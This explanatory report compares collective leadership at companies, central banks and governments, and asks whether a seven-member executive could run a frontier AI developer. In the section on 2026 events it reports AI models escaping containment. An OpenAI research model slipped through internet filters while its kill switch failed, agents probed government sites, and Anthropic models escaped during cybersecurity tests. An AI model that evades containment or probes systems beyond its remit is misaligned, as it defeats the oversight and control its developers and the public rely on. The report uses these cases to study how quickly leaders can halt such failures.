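SAP has had co-chief executives several times. Bill McDermott and Jim Hagemann Snabe shared the post from 2010 to 2014. Jennifer Morgan and Christian Klein shared it only from October 2019 to April 2020, when SAP made Klein sole chief executive, saying that the pandemic called for quick action under a clear leadership structure.

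A chair who controls information and represents the company in public can become its head without any change in the rules. The Swiss guard against this by changing their president every year, but German boards have no such rule.

### Huawei rotates its leader but kept its founder

Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips, has rotated its top posts for more than 20 years. Guo Ping, then its acting chief executive, described how this began in *Huawei's Guo Ping on his company's unusual governance structure* (Lev-Ram, 2013). In 2004 the consulting firm Mercer helped Huawei set up an executive team and proposed that the founder, Ren Zhengfei, chair it. Ren refused, so eight people took turns chairing it.

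In 2012 Huawei went further and had three people take six-month turns as chief executive. InvestSMART's *A collective of Huawei emperors* suggests that a 53% fall in earnings the year before may have prompted the change. By Guo's account, the acting chief executive was responsible for the financial results and led in emergencies. A team of seven decided together on matters such as senior promotions and pay. The acting chief executive could settle some questions alone, while others needed a majority. The largest questions went to the board, which met monthly and included all seven.

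Huawei's system of rotating chief executives was quite close to the Swiss model, but it did not last in that form. In 2018 the company replaced them with rotating chairs and had one chief executive, Ren Zhengfei (Caixin Global, *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes*, 2018). Ren also has a veto, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO*. A sceptical TechCentral column called the chairman's post an honorific and counted three leaders at Huawei, or perhaps five.

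Huawei still describes its system as collective. Its *Corporate Governance* states that "the company's fate cannot be tied to any single individual". The board has 17 members, including Ren, and met 13 times in 2025. It approves the strategy, the budget and senior appointments, and manages major emergencies. A separate supervisory board of 15 monitors the directors and attends their meetings without a vote. An elected commission chooses the members of both boards, and the shareholders' meeting then confirms them. Guo told Lev-Ram that all of Huawei's shareholders were employees, so no outside investor could demand a single head.

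Huawei's rotating chair has more authority than a Swiss president. Huawei's *Executives* calls the chair the company's "foremost leader" during the term. David Wang held the post from April to September 2026, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* (2026), and led both the board and its executive committee. Huawei therefore has one leader at a time, but none holds the post long enough to build a personal following in it.

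Huawei's sales more than tripled between 2011 and 2018, fell by over a quarter in 2021 under American sanctions, and then largely recovered. Rotating its leaders evidently did not stop the company from growing or from surviving a severe crisis. But Ren, the founder, was there the whole time, so it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. The system will face a harder test when he is no longer there to break a deadlock.

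### New Zealand takes interest rates away from one person

New Zealand's central bank offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Under a 1989 law, its governor alone was responsible for interest-rate decisions. Since April 2019, a Monetary Policy Committee of up to seven people has made those decisions.

The government justified the change by saying that a single decision-maker placed too much weight on one person's judgement, that a group could draw on wider knowledge, and that most other central banks already used committees. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson had recommended a committee to an earlier government in 2001. The change was smaller in practice than it looked, because the governor had been deciding with a group of senior colleagues for some years before 2019.

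The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's Monetary Policy Committee began with four members from the bank's staff and three from outside. The finance minister appoints them on the recommendation of the bank's board. The governor chairs the committee and remains the bank's chief executive. Members seek consensus and vote by simple majority only if they can't reach it, according to MPA's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand reforms Monetary Policy Committee Charter*. If they tie, the governor's vote decides.

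At first the committee also kept some of its disagreements private, much as the Swiss do. *Who voted for what* (Tibshraeny, 2026) explains that the committee disclosed when members had voted differently, but not who had voted for what. It did not report a split vote until May 2023, four years after it started. In Newstalk ZB's *'Baby step'* (2026), Michael Reddell, a former economist at the bank, still described a failure to reach consensus as fairly rare.

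#### What the reviews found

During the pandemic, its first large test, the committee cut the main interest rate to 0.25% in March 2020 and later bought government bonds on a large scale. The bank's own review in 2022 found nine areas for improvement, according to the NZ Herald. The review also recorded that the committee had accepted early on that it might regret doing too much, because it thought doing too little was more dangerous. A later internal review concluded that the bank could have acted earlier or more aggressively against inflation (RNZ, *Reserve Bank could have responded quicker to tackle Covid inflation*, 2025).

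The government then commissioned an independent review from Athanasios Orphanides, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Archer, a former assistant governor. Its scope included how the committee made decisions, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026). Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026) reports that the reviewers found the first response appropriate and effective but the withdrawal of stimulus too slow. Inflation reached 7.3%. According to interest.co.nz's *'The stimulus was too strong for too long'* (2026), policy took a full year to adjust after the stimulus had achieved its purpose.

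New Zealand started raising rates in October 2021, before the American and European central banks, which also decide by committee. A group that prefers to agree may wait until the last doubter is convinced, but that may not explain New Zealand's delay. All three banks misread the same unusual data at about the same time, so a single governor with the same forecasts might well have been just as late. This fits the jury theorem, which implies that extra members help little when the evidence misleads everyone.

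#### From shared decisions to named votes

Anna Breman became governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand in December 2025. Under the charter that took effect on 30 April 2026, the bank now names who voted for what. According to the bank's *Enhanced Monetary Policy Committee transparency changes announced* (2026), the committee also intends to attribute important differences of opinion to individual members, even when everyone accepts the final decision, and encourages members to explain their own views in public. The committee still looks for consensus first, and the bank will review the charter after 12 months. Paul Conway, the bank's chief economist and a committee member, wanted members to be accountable for their views but did not want "a soap opera", according to interest.co.nz's *RBNZ’s Paul Conway talks inflation mandate, increased transparency*.

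After seven years, New Zealand moved away from Swiss collegiality, under which a minister who loses a vote must defend the result. Committee members in Wellington may now publicly explain why they think a decision was wrong.

There were six members at the first meeting under the new charter, in May 2026, because one seat had been vacant since March 2025. The three outsiders wanted to raise rates and the three staff members did not. Breman's deciding vote kept rates on hold, so the decision had in effect gone back to a single governor. BNZ, a commercial bank, wrote in *A Hawkish Hold* (2026) that accountability for the decision "largely rests on her shoulders". Critics immediately accused her of being soft on inflation.

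The finance minister appointed Rebecca Williams, a senior manager at the bank, to the empty seat for a one-year term from October, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *New Monetary Policy Committee member appointed* (2026). On 28 October the committee voted down a quarter-point rise by four to three, although all seven agreed that rates would probably have to go up, according to Central Banking's *RBNZ delivers surprise hold in split decision* (2026). The decision surprised investors, and the currency fell. If the staff and the outsiders divide as they did in May, the four staff members can now win without a deciding vote. An AI developer would have the same problem if it put four of the chief executive's subordinates on a committee of seven.

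The New Zealand committee decides one kind of question, eight times a year, with a large staff to prepare the figures. It is a useful precedent for giving release decisions to a group while a chief executive runs the rest of the company. It is a much weaker precedent for replacing the chief executive with a group, which New Zealand never did.

### American cities try department heads as a government

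In September 1900 a hurricane destroyed much of Galveston, Texas, and killed at least 6,000 people. Local businessmen had little confidence in the mayor and council and persuaded the state to replace them in 1901 with five commissioners. One served as mayor and chaired the meetings. Each of the others took charge of a department: finance, police and fire, water and sewerage, or streets and public property. The five passed the city's laws together.

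Galveston recovered, and other cities copied its commission. Des Moines, Iowa, adopted a version in 1907 that let voters recall commissioners and challenge their decisions in a referendum. By about 1920, some 500 cities had a commission. The early results probably made the system look better than it was, because these cities often adopted it together with other reforms, and Galveston also had money and outside help for rebuilding.

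The weaknesses came from giving each commissioner a department. Commissioners fought for their own budgets and tended not to challenge one another's, so nobody looked after the city as a whole. Voters chose people who campaigned well, some of whom had never run anything like a fire service or a waterworks. The same five people approved, carried out and checked the spending, so no separate body could correct them.

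From the 1910s reformers turned to another plan, in which an elected council hires a professional manager to run the departments. Dayton, Ohio, made the plan famous by adopting it after a flood in 1913. Its supporters compared it to a company whose board of directors appoints an executive. Cities were replacing their commissions, which resembled the Swiss model, with this corporate-style plan. Galveston itself gave up its commission in 1960.

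Some cities gave up the commission for a different reason. Cities usually elected commissioners citywide, which let a white majority win every seat, and in the 1970s and 1980s voting rights lawsuits pushed several southern cities to change. We can learn little about shared management from those cases, because the problem was how the cities held elections.

Portland, Oregon, was the last large city governed by a commission, a system it kept for more than a century. Its mayor assigned departments to the commissioners and could take them back, which no Swiss president can do. Voters rejected a change in 2007 but approved one in 2022, after complaints about poor coordination between departments and about citywide elections. Since January 2025 Portland has had a larger council, elected by district, and a professional administrator who manages the departments under the mayor.

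### Uruguay abolishes its presidency

José Batlle y Ordóñez, who was president of Uruguay twice in the early twentieth century, admired the Swiss system and saw a collective executive as protection against dictators. His 1913 plan for one led to a compromise in which a president shared power with a nine-member council from 1919. In 1933 President Gabriel Terra seized full control and abolished the council.

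In 1951, Uruguayan voters approved a purer form of collective leadership, with no separate president. From March 1952, a National Council of nine governed the country. The largest party received six seats and the second-largest three, and members of the majority took turns presiding for a year each. Voters elected the whole council every four years. The council appointed ministers to run the ministries rather than giving those jobs to its own members.

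Uruguay's council governed while the economy worsened. Wool prices fell after the Korean War, the economy stagnated from the mid-1950s, and inflation came close to 90% in 1965. Critics thought the council too slow and too divided to respond. Rival factions within the majority party bargained over policy, and the two big parties divided public jobs between them. Voters restored the presidency in November 1966, and Óscar Gestido, a former council member, took office the following March.

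The council failed to solve the crisis, but so did the presidency that replaced it. Inflation was higher still in 1967. Gestido died that December, and his successor relied heavily on emergency powers. In 1973 an elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, dissolved parliament with the army's support, which began 12 years of dictatorship. Presidents had also dissolved parliament in 1933 and 1942, whereas the National Council never did. The economic record is therefore weak evidence for or against collective government, but the political record gives some support to Batlle's original argument.

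The council also differed from the Swiss one in that a single party always had six of the nine votes, which may have mattered because that party could govern without persuading anyone in the other. In Switzerland no party has a majority, so each must win over others to get anything done.

### Which conditions could a company reproduce?

The table compares the cases. The third column lists who could settle a dispute when the group could not agree.

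| Case | Who chose the leaders | Who could settle a dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired chief executives | Boards or founders | Often a strong chair or owner | Some lasted decades, others months |
| German management boards | Supervisory boards | A majority, in practice often the chair | Still the rule, but many have a dominant chair |
| Huawei | An elected commission, then shareholders | A founder with a veto | Rotation since 2004, in changing forms |
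| New Zealand's committee | The finance minister | A majority, or the governor in a tie | In place since 2019, with named votes since 2026 |
| American city commissions | Voters | A majority, with no body above it | Nearly all replaced |
| Uruguay's National Council | Voters | The majority party's six members | Replaced in 1967 |
| Swiss Federal Council | Parliament | A majority, or the president in a tie | In place since 1848 |

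Most of the arrangements that lasted have a person or body outside the group with authority over it. But Uruguay also had a parliament, so outside authority is not enough to save a council during a long economic decline. The city commissions had neither a body above them nor a central staff to coordinate their departments.

Switzerland's 26 cantons help show which of these features mattered. Each has a government of five or seven directly elected members, each of whom heads a department. This structure is almost the same as the Galveston plan's, yet the cantons have governed themselves this way for generations, so combining equal rank with separate departments is not bound to fail. But every canton also has a legislature that passes the laws and the budget, and a chancellery that coordinates the departments. The cantons also share a political culture, so their successes are not independent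 of one another.

A company could reproduce those two conditions fairly easily. It already has a board of directors above its management, and it could hire a central staff. The political conditions are harder to copy. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a national vote on a new law by signing a petition within 100 days. A large party left out of government could use such votes repeatedly to block its rivals' plans, so the big parties have good reason to share power and compromise. Three outvoted executives can argue, resign or complain to the board, but they can't put the decision to a vote of the staff or the public.

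The board may therefore partly serve the purpose that the threat of a referendum serves in Switzerland, because the majority has a reason to take objections seriously if outvoted executives can appeal to the board. But a board that heard every complaint from seven heads would soon be running the company itself. Feigen and colleagues warn boards against becoming a court of appeal for quarrelling chief executives, and advise them to hear a dispute only if both sides bring it jointly.

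## Can a collective executive decide fast enough?

A collective executive can decide within a day when it has to, as the Swiss government did in two bank rescues. The government's long delays came before those decisions, mostly because ministers lacked information or had chosen not to act. Some halts at an AI developer must happen within seconds, which is too fast for either a committee or a chief executive.

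SAP gave the need for quick action as its reason for returning to a single chief executive in 2020, and critics of Uruguay's council called it slow. Whether seven heads would be too slow for a frontier AI developer depends on the decision:

- Stopping something, such as a model that has escaped its test environment, can take only seconds or minutes.
- An outside demand, such as a government ultimatum, usually leaves hours or days for an answer.
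- A policy, such as the conditions for training a more capable model, can take weeks or months to settle.

### UBS in 2008: one minister kept the file

UBS and Credit Suisse were the two largest Swiss banks, and the failure of either would have badly damaged the economy. The main account of how the government handled UBS is *The Swiss authorities under the pressure of the financial crisis* (2010), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Control Committees of the Federal Assembly.

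In January 2008 the heads of the central bank and the banking regulator warned the finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, that UBS was in enough trouble for the state to prepare to step in. Merz's ministry worked on options, but he did not tell the full Federal Council how serious the situation was, because he feared a leak would move the stock market. The economics minister learned of the options in April and did not tell the others either. From April to September, the council did not deal with the financial crisis.

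Then the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and UBS's position worsened within days. On 20 September the central bank and the regulator contacted Merz again. He had a heart attack that evening. The justice minister stood in for him and led the response with that year's president, Pascal Couchepin. UBS formally asked for help on 14 October, and the council approved a rescue the next day. The state put in 6 billion francs, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of assets that UBS could not sell.

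Couchepin had first used the council's committee for economic affairs to secure a majority. Three ministers outside the committee had to decide only a day after learning of the plan. The Control Committees of the Federal Assembly objected that a committee should prepare the council's decisions, not bypass it. They still judged the rescue timely and effective.

The rescue could be quick because the central bank, the regulator and finance officials had been planning for a bank failure since the late 1990s. Their crisis plan gave the full council no defined role, and the council approved a package it had done little to shape. A company with well-prepared staff could probably act as fast under seven heads as under one, but seven heads who only approve what the staff bring them add little judgement of their own.

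The council did worse on a slower problem at the same bank. American authorities were investigating whether UBS had helped customers evade tax, and wanted the customers' names. The Swiss regulator learned of this in March 2008. Merz first mentioned it briefly on 19 September to the council, which did not discuss it properly until December. By then an American indictment that could have ruined UBS seemed close. The council asked the regulator to prevent the indictment, and in February 2009 the regulator handed over the customer data. The inquiry concluded that the council had left itself no room to act and had abdicated its responsibility.

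Along with secrecy, collegiality was part of the problem. According to the inquiry, ministers avoided asking repeatedly about a colleague's file, and were reluctant to object in writing, because the colleague might see this as an attack on collegiality. The procedure that should give every minister a say thus failed when it mattered. In *Zusatzbotschaft zur Regierungsreform* (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidg. Räte, 2011), a letter on the planned reform of the government, the same committees wrote that each minister's control of a ministry dominated in practice, and that a lasting and "not unjustified" fear of leaks made ministries hold information back.

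About a year after the inquiry, the committees found that the government was better prepared and coordinated but still lacked leadership on some issues, according to Swissinfo's *Government crisis management improved*.

### Credit Suisse: years of delay, then five days

After 2008 many countries created a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee that lets the central bank lend to a failing bank that has run out of good collateral. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, recommended one in 2016. The Swiss central bank and the regulator wanted Switzerland to have one by 2018. The Federal Council did not settle its main features until spring 2022, and the bill was still before parliament in December 2024, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024).

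The delay mattered in October 2022, when rumours about Credit Suisse led customers to withdraw more than 100 billion francs. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) argued that the authorities could have stepped in that autumn without emergency law if the guarantee had been in place.

#### Briefings without paper

In August, the council had heard only a summary of the bank's condition. The head of the central bank gave the ministers their first long briefing on 2 November. They scheduled an extra meeting for 4 November and asked the finance ministry for a written note. That evening, the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, had the meeting cancelled. He explained that the authorities' steering committee had decided against requesting the guarantee, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public reaction. The inquiry dates the committee's decision to 7 November, after the meeting was cancelled.

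Throughout the autumn Maurer briefed his colleagues only orally, and they complained about it. When he left office at the end of the year, he told his successor, Karin Keller-Sutter, that the bank was stable, although it had run into further difficulties around Christmas. The council received its first documents on the matter on 1 February 2023.

Maurer rejected the criticism. Swissinfo's *Former Swiss finance minister slams report on Credit Suisse collapse* quotes him as saying that he had concealed nothing and would do the same again. He did not trust the administration to keep a secret, and thought a leak could bring down the bank and perhaps start a global crisis. His fear of leaks was reasonable, but he did not address a drawback of oral briefings. Six busy people who hear about a complicated danger at the end of a meeting cannot check the figures or compare them with last month's, and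 a successor has no written record to consult.

#### From Wednesday to Sunday

On Wednesday, 15 March 2023, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and the shares plunged. The steering committee of the finance ministry, the central bank and the regulator met at noon. It gave itself until Sunday evening, before the Asian markets opened, and contacted UBS about a takeover. UBS presented its conditions at a meeting in Zurich at four o'clock.

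The Federal Council met on Thursday afternoon and adopted the missing guarantee by emergency ordinance, which took effect at seven that evening. It had spent years on the ordinary law but needed only about a day for the emergency version. It met again on each of the next three days, using a messaging app to arrange the sessions. The central bank, the regulator and the two banks regularly attended.

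Keller-Sutter, the head of the central bank and a senior finance official did most of the bargaining, within limits the council set. On Sunday the council was prepared to increase the state's guarantees if UBS raised its first offer of 1 billion francs. The banks agreed that afternoon. The council approved the package, and a parliamentary committee released the money before six o'clock.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee considered the solution appropriate but found weaknesses in how the council reached it. The ministers did not hear about the costs of the alternatives until Saturday, and then only orally. Three options were ready on Sunday, but the committee could not establish which one the authorities would have chosen if the merger had failed.

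The Swiss Federal Council replied in *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024) that it had been properly informed and able to act throughout early 2023. It credited its success partly to the small number of people involved, which had prevented leaks until the final days. It also rejected a recommendation to ensure written briefings in comparable cases, saying no standard solution would fit.

### How much of the delay came from collegiality?

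The seven members decided within about a day of receiving a rescue proposal. Neither inquiry found that they had argued for too long while a bank was failing, and the long delays had other causes.

Merz and Maurer withheld information or limited how their colleagues received it. A single leader can also be left uninformed. Volkswagen's managers were afraid to give their chairman bad news, and a chief executive who never hears about a security breach can't respond to it. But a collective has to inform more people, which gives someone worried about leaks more reason to stay silent. When Alexander Hamilton argued for a single American president in 1788, he counted secrecy as well as speed among the advantages.

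The size of this disadvantage depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. One person keeps the secret 99% of the time, and seven people keep it 93% of the time. But regulators, lawyers and staff usually know a secret of this kind before it reaches the top. If 20 people know it, it stays secret 82% of the time, and telling six more lowers that to 77%. The ministers' party loyalties may make them more likely to leak than this, while executives whose wealth depends on the company's shares have less reason to leak.

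Other delays were policy choices. The Swiss Federal Council said the lack of a liquidity guarantee resulted from a political process, and the inquiry blamed the reluctance of the government, which was giving great weight to the banks' competitiveness at the time. In November 2022 the authorities could have introduced the guarantee by emergency law but saw no immediate need. A single leader who agreed with them would have waited just as long.

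Collegiality is harder to rule out as a cause of delay in the years before 2022. Other major financial centres, most of them led by a prime minister or president, introduced such guarantees quickly. A government of rival parties that looks for a solution everyone can accept may well take longer to pass an unpopular safeguard. But the banks were also unusually large relative to the Swiss economy, which gave them more influence than banks have elsewhere, and there isn't enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

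The clearest drawback of collegial leadership is that members are reluctant to question how their colleagues run their departments. An AI developer led by seven people would face the same risk if each ran a department. The head of research might hesitate to ask the head of security, for the third week in a row, whether the company had fixed a known weakness. A company could lower this risk by making a central staff office responsible for asking such questions, so that nobody has to take them personally.

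### Fast and slow computer companies

The Swiss cases concern a government in a crisis. The best-known evidence on ordinary business decisions comes from Kathleen Eisenhardt, who studies strategy and organisation at Stanford University. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) covers eight makers of small computers in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing rapidly. Eisenhardt and her team interviewed every member of each company's top management and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance.

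Four companies decided quickly and four slowly. Eisenhardt gives an average of 2.8 months for the fast companies and 14 for the slow ones, although the durations she lists for the ten decisions average 2.4 and 12 months. Either way, the slow companies took about five times as long.

She found no link between speed and how much power the chief executive held. At one company, which she calls Alpha, an autocratic chief executive worked alone on a product plan for most of a year, but his whole team opposed it. With a deadline less than a month away, he picked another product without consulting anyone. At another company, Presidential, the managers did everything by consensus. They argued for a year about developing a product with an American partner, and settled the matter only after several opponents had left. One executive said that consensus in effect gave everyone a veto.

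All four fast companies used a method that one of their managers called "consensus with qualification". The team first tried to agree. If it could not, the chief executive heard everyone and then decided, often together with the executive responsible for that area. Most executives accepted this because they cared more about having a say than about making the final decision.

Seven equals have no chief executive to break a deadlock, but they can break it in two other ways. They can let the member responsible for the field decide, which is quick but gives each member sole control of their field. Or they can take a majority vote, which ends an argument as surely as a chief executive's ruling, provided someone calls the vote. The Swiss council seldom votes, and a company that copied this habit without a time limit could end up like Presidential.

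The fast companies also tracked sales, cash and engineering progress closely, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week. They compared several options at once. When one company's preferred partner withdrew from an alliance, its president quickly made a deal with the second choice. The Swiss negotiators of March 2023 also had alternatives ready, but their council lacked the steady flow of figures that Eisenhardt thinks helps a team recognise problems early and practise responding together.

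The study is better evidence for shared deliberation than for shared power, because all eight companies had a chief executive. It is also small, and the largest company had 500 employees. The fast companies performed better, but Eisenhardt calls that evidence tenuous because so much else affects performance. Shepherd (2020) notes that the few studies of decision speed conflict, and that nobody has established whether speed helps or harms decision quality.

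### What AI developers had to decide in 2026

Events in 2026 tested how quickly AI developers could respond. The table shows the time involved and, where the companies or the government disclosed it, who decided.

| Event | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, February | About three days to answer | Dario Amodei gave the answer |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, June | 19 days until they were back | The US Commerce Department |
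| Alert about an escaped OpenAI model, September | 15 minutes, then 3 more to reach a person | A monitoring system, then human reviewers |
| OpenAI's pause in training, September | Between a few hours and five days after the escape | OpenAI, with no person named |
| OpenAI's new procedure for halting research jobs, November | 35 seconds from the order | Software, on instruction or automatically |
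| Anthropic's delay in training its next model, November | At least six weeks of delay | "We", in Amodei's words |

#### Two demands from the government

In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After weeks of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday the 24th and gave the company until late Friday afternoon to agree. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

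Three days would have been enough for a body like the Federal Council, which arranged most of a bank merger in that time. Seven heads could also have agreed their limits during the weeks of negotiation. Unity is probably a bigger problem than speed. An official who knew that three of the seven wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms could press members separately, or wait for one of the other four to change sides. The Swiss approach is to keep the split secret and have every member defend the decision. A single negotiator also helps. The inquiry into Credit Suisse criticised the authorities for not giving the banks a central point of contact, although the government replied that this had caused no problems.

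On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had to carry out the order quickly, but that is a task for operations staff. The company's leaders had to decide how to get the models back, and they had days to do that.

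#### OpenAI's escape and its pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's own account. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

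OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. An Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents that day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September, the day of the escape, to 1 October. The difference matters for judging how fast OpenAI's leaders acted, but even the shorter interval would have left time to consult a seven-member council by telephone.

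OpenAI paused twice in three months. The first pause followed an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which Condon dates to July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped. In September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Deciding when to resume took longer than deciding to stop, and there was plenty of time to do it collectively.

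In November OpenAI published a faster procedure. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet. When someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). No chief executive could read an alert, understand it and give an order in that time, so the change in procedure matters more here than who runs the company.

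Even a perfect shutdown switch can't help until somebody notices the problem. In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three escapes by its models, according to 北京商报. Two outside companies the models had reached did not know until Anthropic told them. In those cases, the delay came in detecting the escapes, before any leader had a decision to make.

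#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed training its next model as a matter of policy, without an incident forcing it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require better security and alignment before training the model. It therefore moved the start from November to January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

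Amodei disclosed the training delay in an essay on 30 November, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it the same day. His "we" could mean the chief executive and a few advisers, the board or the seven founders. Whoever made the decision had no deadline. If seven equals had needed two more weeks to reach the same decision, the main danger would have been that training started in the meantime.

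The rule for what happens before a decision therefore matters as much as the speed of deciding. If training may start unless the seven object, a risky project can begin before they have decided. Requiring their approval first means that a slow decision delays the company and costs it money, but an unready project does not start while they deliberate.

### Delegating the emergency

A developer led by seven people could leave urgent decisions to fewer people. Switzerland does this by letting its president act alone when the council cannot meet. The simplest arrangement lets one person stop an activity but requires the full group to decide whether to restart it.

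Suppose each of the seven members can be reached within ten minutes 70% of the time, independently of the others. A company that relies on one chief executive would then get an answer that quickly in 70% of emergencies. At least four of the seven would be available 87% of the time, so a quorum is easier to reach than a particular person. At least one would be available more than 99.9% of the time. A chief executive with a list of deputies could do as well, so this is an argument for delegation under either structure. The figures for the group are too high if members are often unavailable at the same time, for example because they are on the same flight or asleep in the same time zone.

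Letting any of the seven members order a halt at any time would produce more false alarms. If each made a needless halt on one day in a thousand, the company would have about 2.5 needless halts a year, compared with about one every three years if only one member held the power at a time. A rota would therefore work better. It would put one member on duty, with a named deputy, and let engineers stop a job whenever agreed warning signs appear.

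A deputy must know the files before taking over. Merz had not briefed the Swiss justice minister on the American demand for customer data when she took over from him in 2008, and the dispute was already six months old. The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidg. Räte later suggested that the ministries' senior officials keep deputies informed in ordinary times. They also wanted the council's committees to report to all seven members after every meeting and to have their support staff in the Chancellery instead of the ministry in charge. At an AI developer, these measures would make it harder for a small emergency group to become the real leadership.

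A negotiation needs a different kind of delegation. One or two members could deal with a government or a supplier within limits that all seven had set, and return to the group for anything beyond them, much as the Swiss negotiators did in March 2023. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee pointed out that the joint approach can make it unclear who is ultimately responsible.

The power to halt should also depend on what is being halted. OpenAI's September pause affected its internal research and left ChatGPT running. Stopping a training run mostly costs the company money, but switching off a model that hospitals or banks use could harm people who had no part in the decision. It would be reasonable to let a duty member suspend research without a colleague's approval but, when the danger allows a few more minutes, require a second signature or a quick call with several colleagues before cutting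 off customers.

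## Who answers for a mistake that seven people made together?

Courts can hold every member of a joint leadership responsible for its decisions. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of managers who had jointly failed to recall a harmful product. The public has more trouble assigning blame, because the Swiss model keeps secret who decided what. For an AI developer, the duty of outvoted members to defend the decision is probably the riskiest part of that model to copy.

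### Hamilton, Bentham and Mill on shared blame

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". He distinguished two ways of holding leaders responsible, censure and punishment, and considered censure more important because leaders lose the public's trust far more often than they break the law. Both require establishing who was at fault, which is harder when several leaders can blame one another. Hamilton expected excuses such as "I was overruled by my council", and doubted that many citizens would bother to check them.

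Hamilton's example came from New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed the governor's nominations. Hamilton therefore objected both to several equal heads and to a single head who needs a council's consent. The second objection also applies to an AI developer with a separate oversight body. If OpenAI's chief executive approved a harmful release and its safety committee let it through, each could blame the other.

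The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that responsibility weakens but survives when an act needs the consent of several officials, since none of them can deny having agreed. But when a majority decides behind closed doors and nobody learns how each member voted, he thought responsibility becomes "a mere name", and he quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that boards "are screens".

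By Mill's standard, requiring two signatures for a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, only weakens responsibility, while a secret majority vote of seven people destroys it. If outsiders knew that a release had passed by four votes to three and blamed one member at random, they would have a three-in-seven chance of blaming someone who had voted against it.

Mill agreed that people who rely only on their own knowledge seldom judge well. He wanted one person to decide after hearing a council whose members put their reasons on record. His model was British India, where the governor-general usually followed the council's majority but could overrule even a unanimous council by recording his own reasons. Mill was praising his former employer, the East India Company, where he had worked for 35 years. Still, his proposal is a serious rival to the Swiss model, because it lets a chief executive benefit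 from other opinions and leaves no doubt about who decided.

In Switzerland, all seven ministers must defend and carry out a joint decision. A minister who loses a vote cannot publicly use the excuse Hamilton predicted, that his colleagues overruled him, so the seven do not spend the following weeks accusing one another. But this rule does not help the public find out whose judgement failed. The inquiry into Credit Suisse criticised the finance minister for keeping his colleagues poorly informed, but it needed access to confidential papers, and he had left office two years earlier.

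### Eight people and eight mice

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they share responsibility. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 participants, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to have a mouse killed. Laboratories had bred the mice for research but could not use them, and would otherwise have gassed them all. The participants learned this only afterwards.

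In one version, each participant decided alone whether to have one mouse killed for money, and 46.0% took the money. In the other, groups of eight decided about eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time without talking, and those who agreed to the killing received €10 each. If even one person agreed, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and all the mice died.

The rule itself explains most of those deaths. If group members had behaved like people deciding alone, a group would still have saved its mice less than 1% of the time. The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% is better evidence of diffused responsibility. Participants who thought their choice was unlikely to be decisive were also much more willing to take the money.

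The economists then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could take €10 or let the charity have €15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. In a surprise second round, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In other groups, members chose one after another, and 145 of the 153 people who knew that someone had already cancelled the donation took the money too.

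Falk and colleagues use the term "replacement logic" for excusing a harmful act because someone else would do it anyway. They conclude that organisations should assign responsibility to individuals.

### How far seven executives resemble those groups

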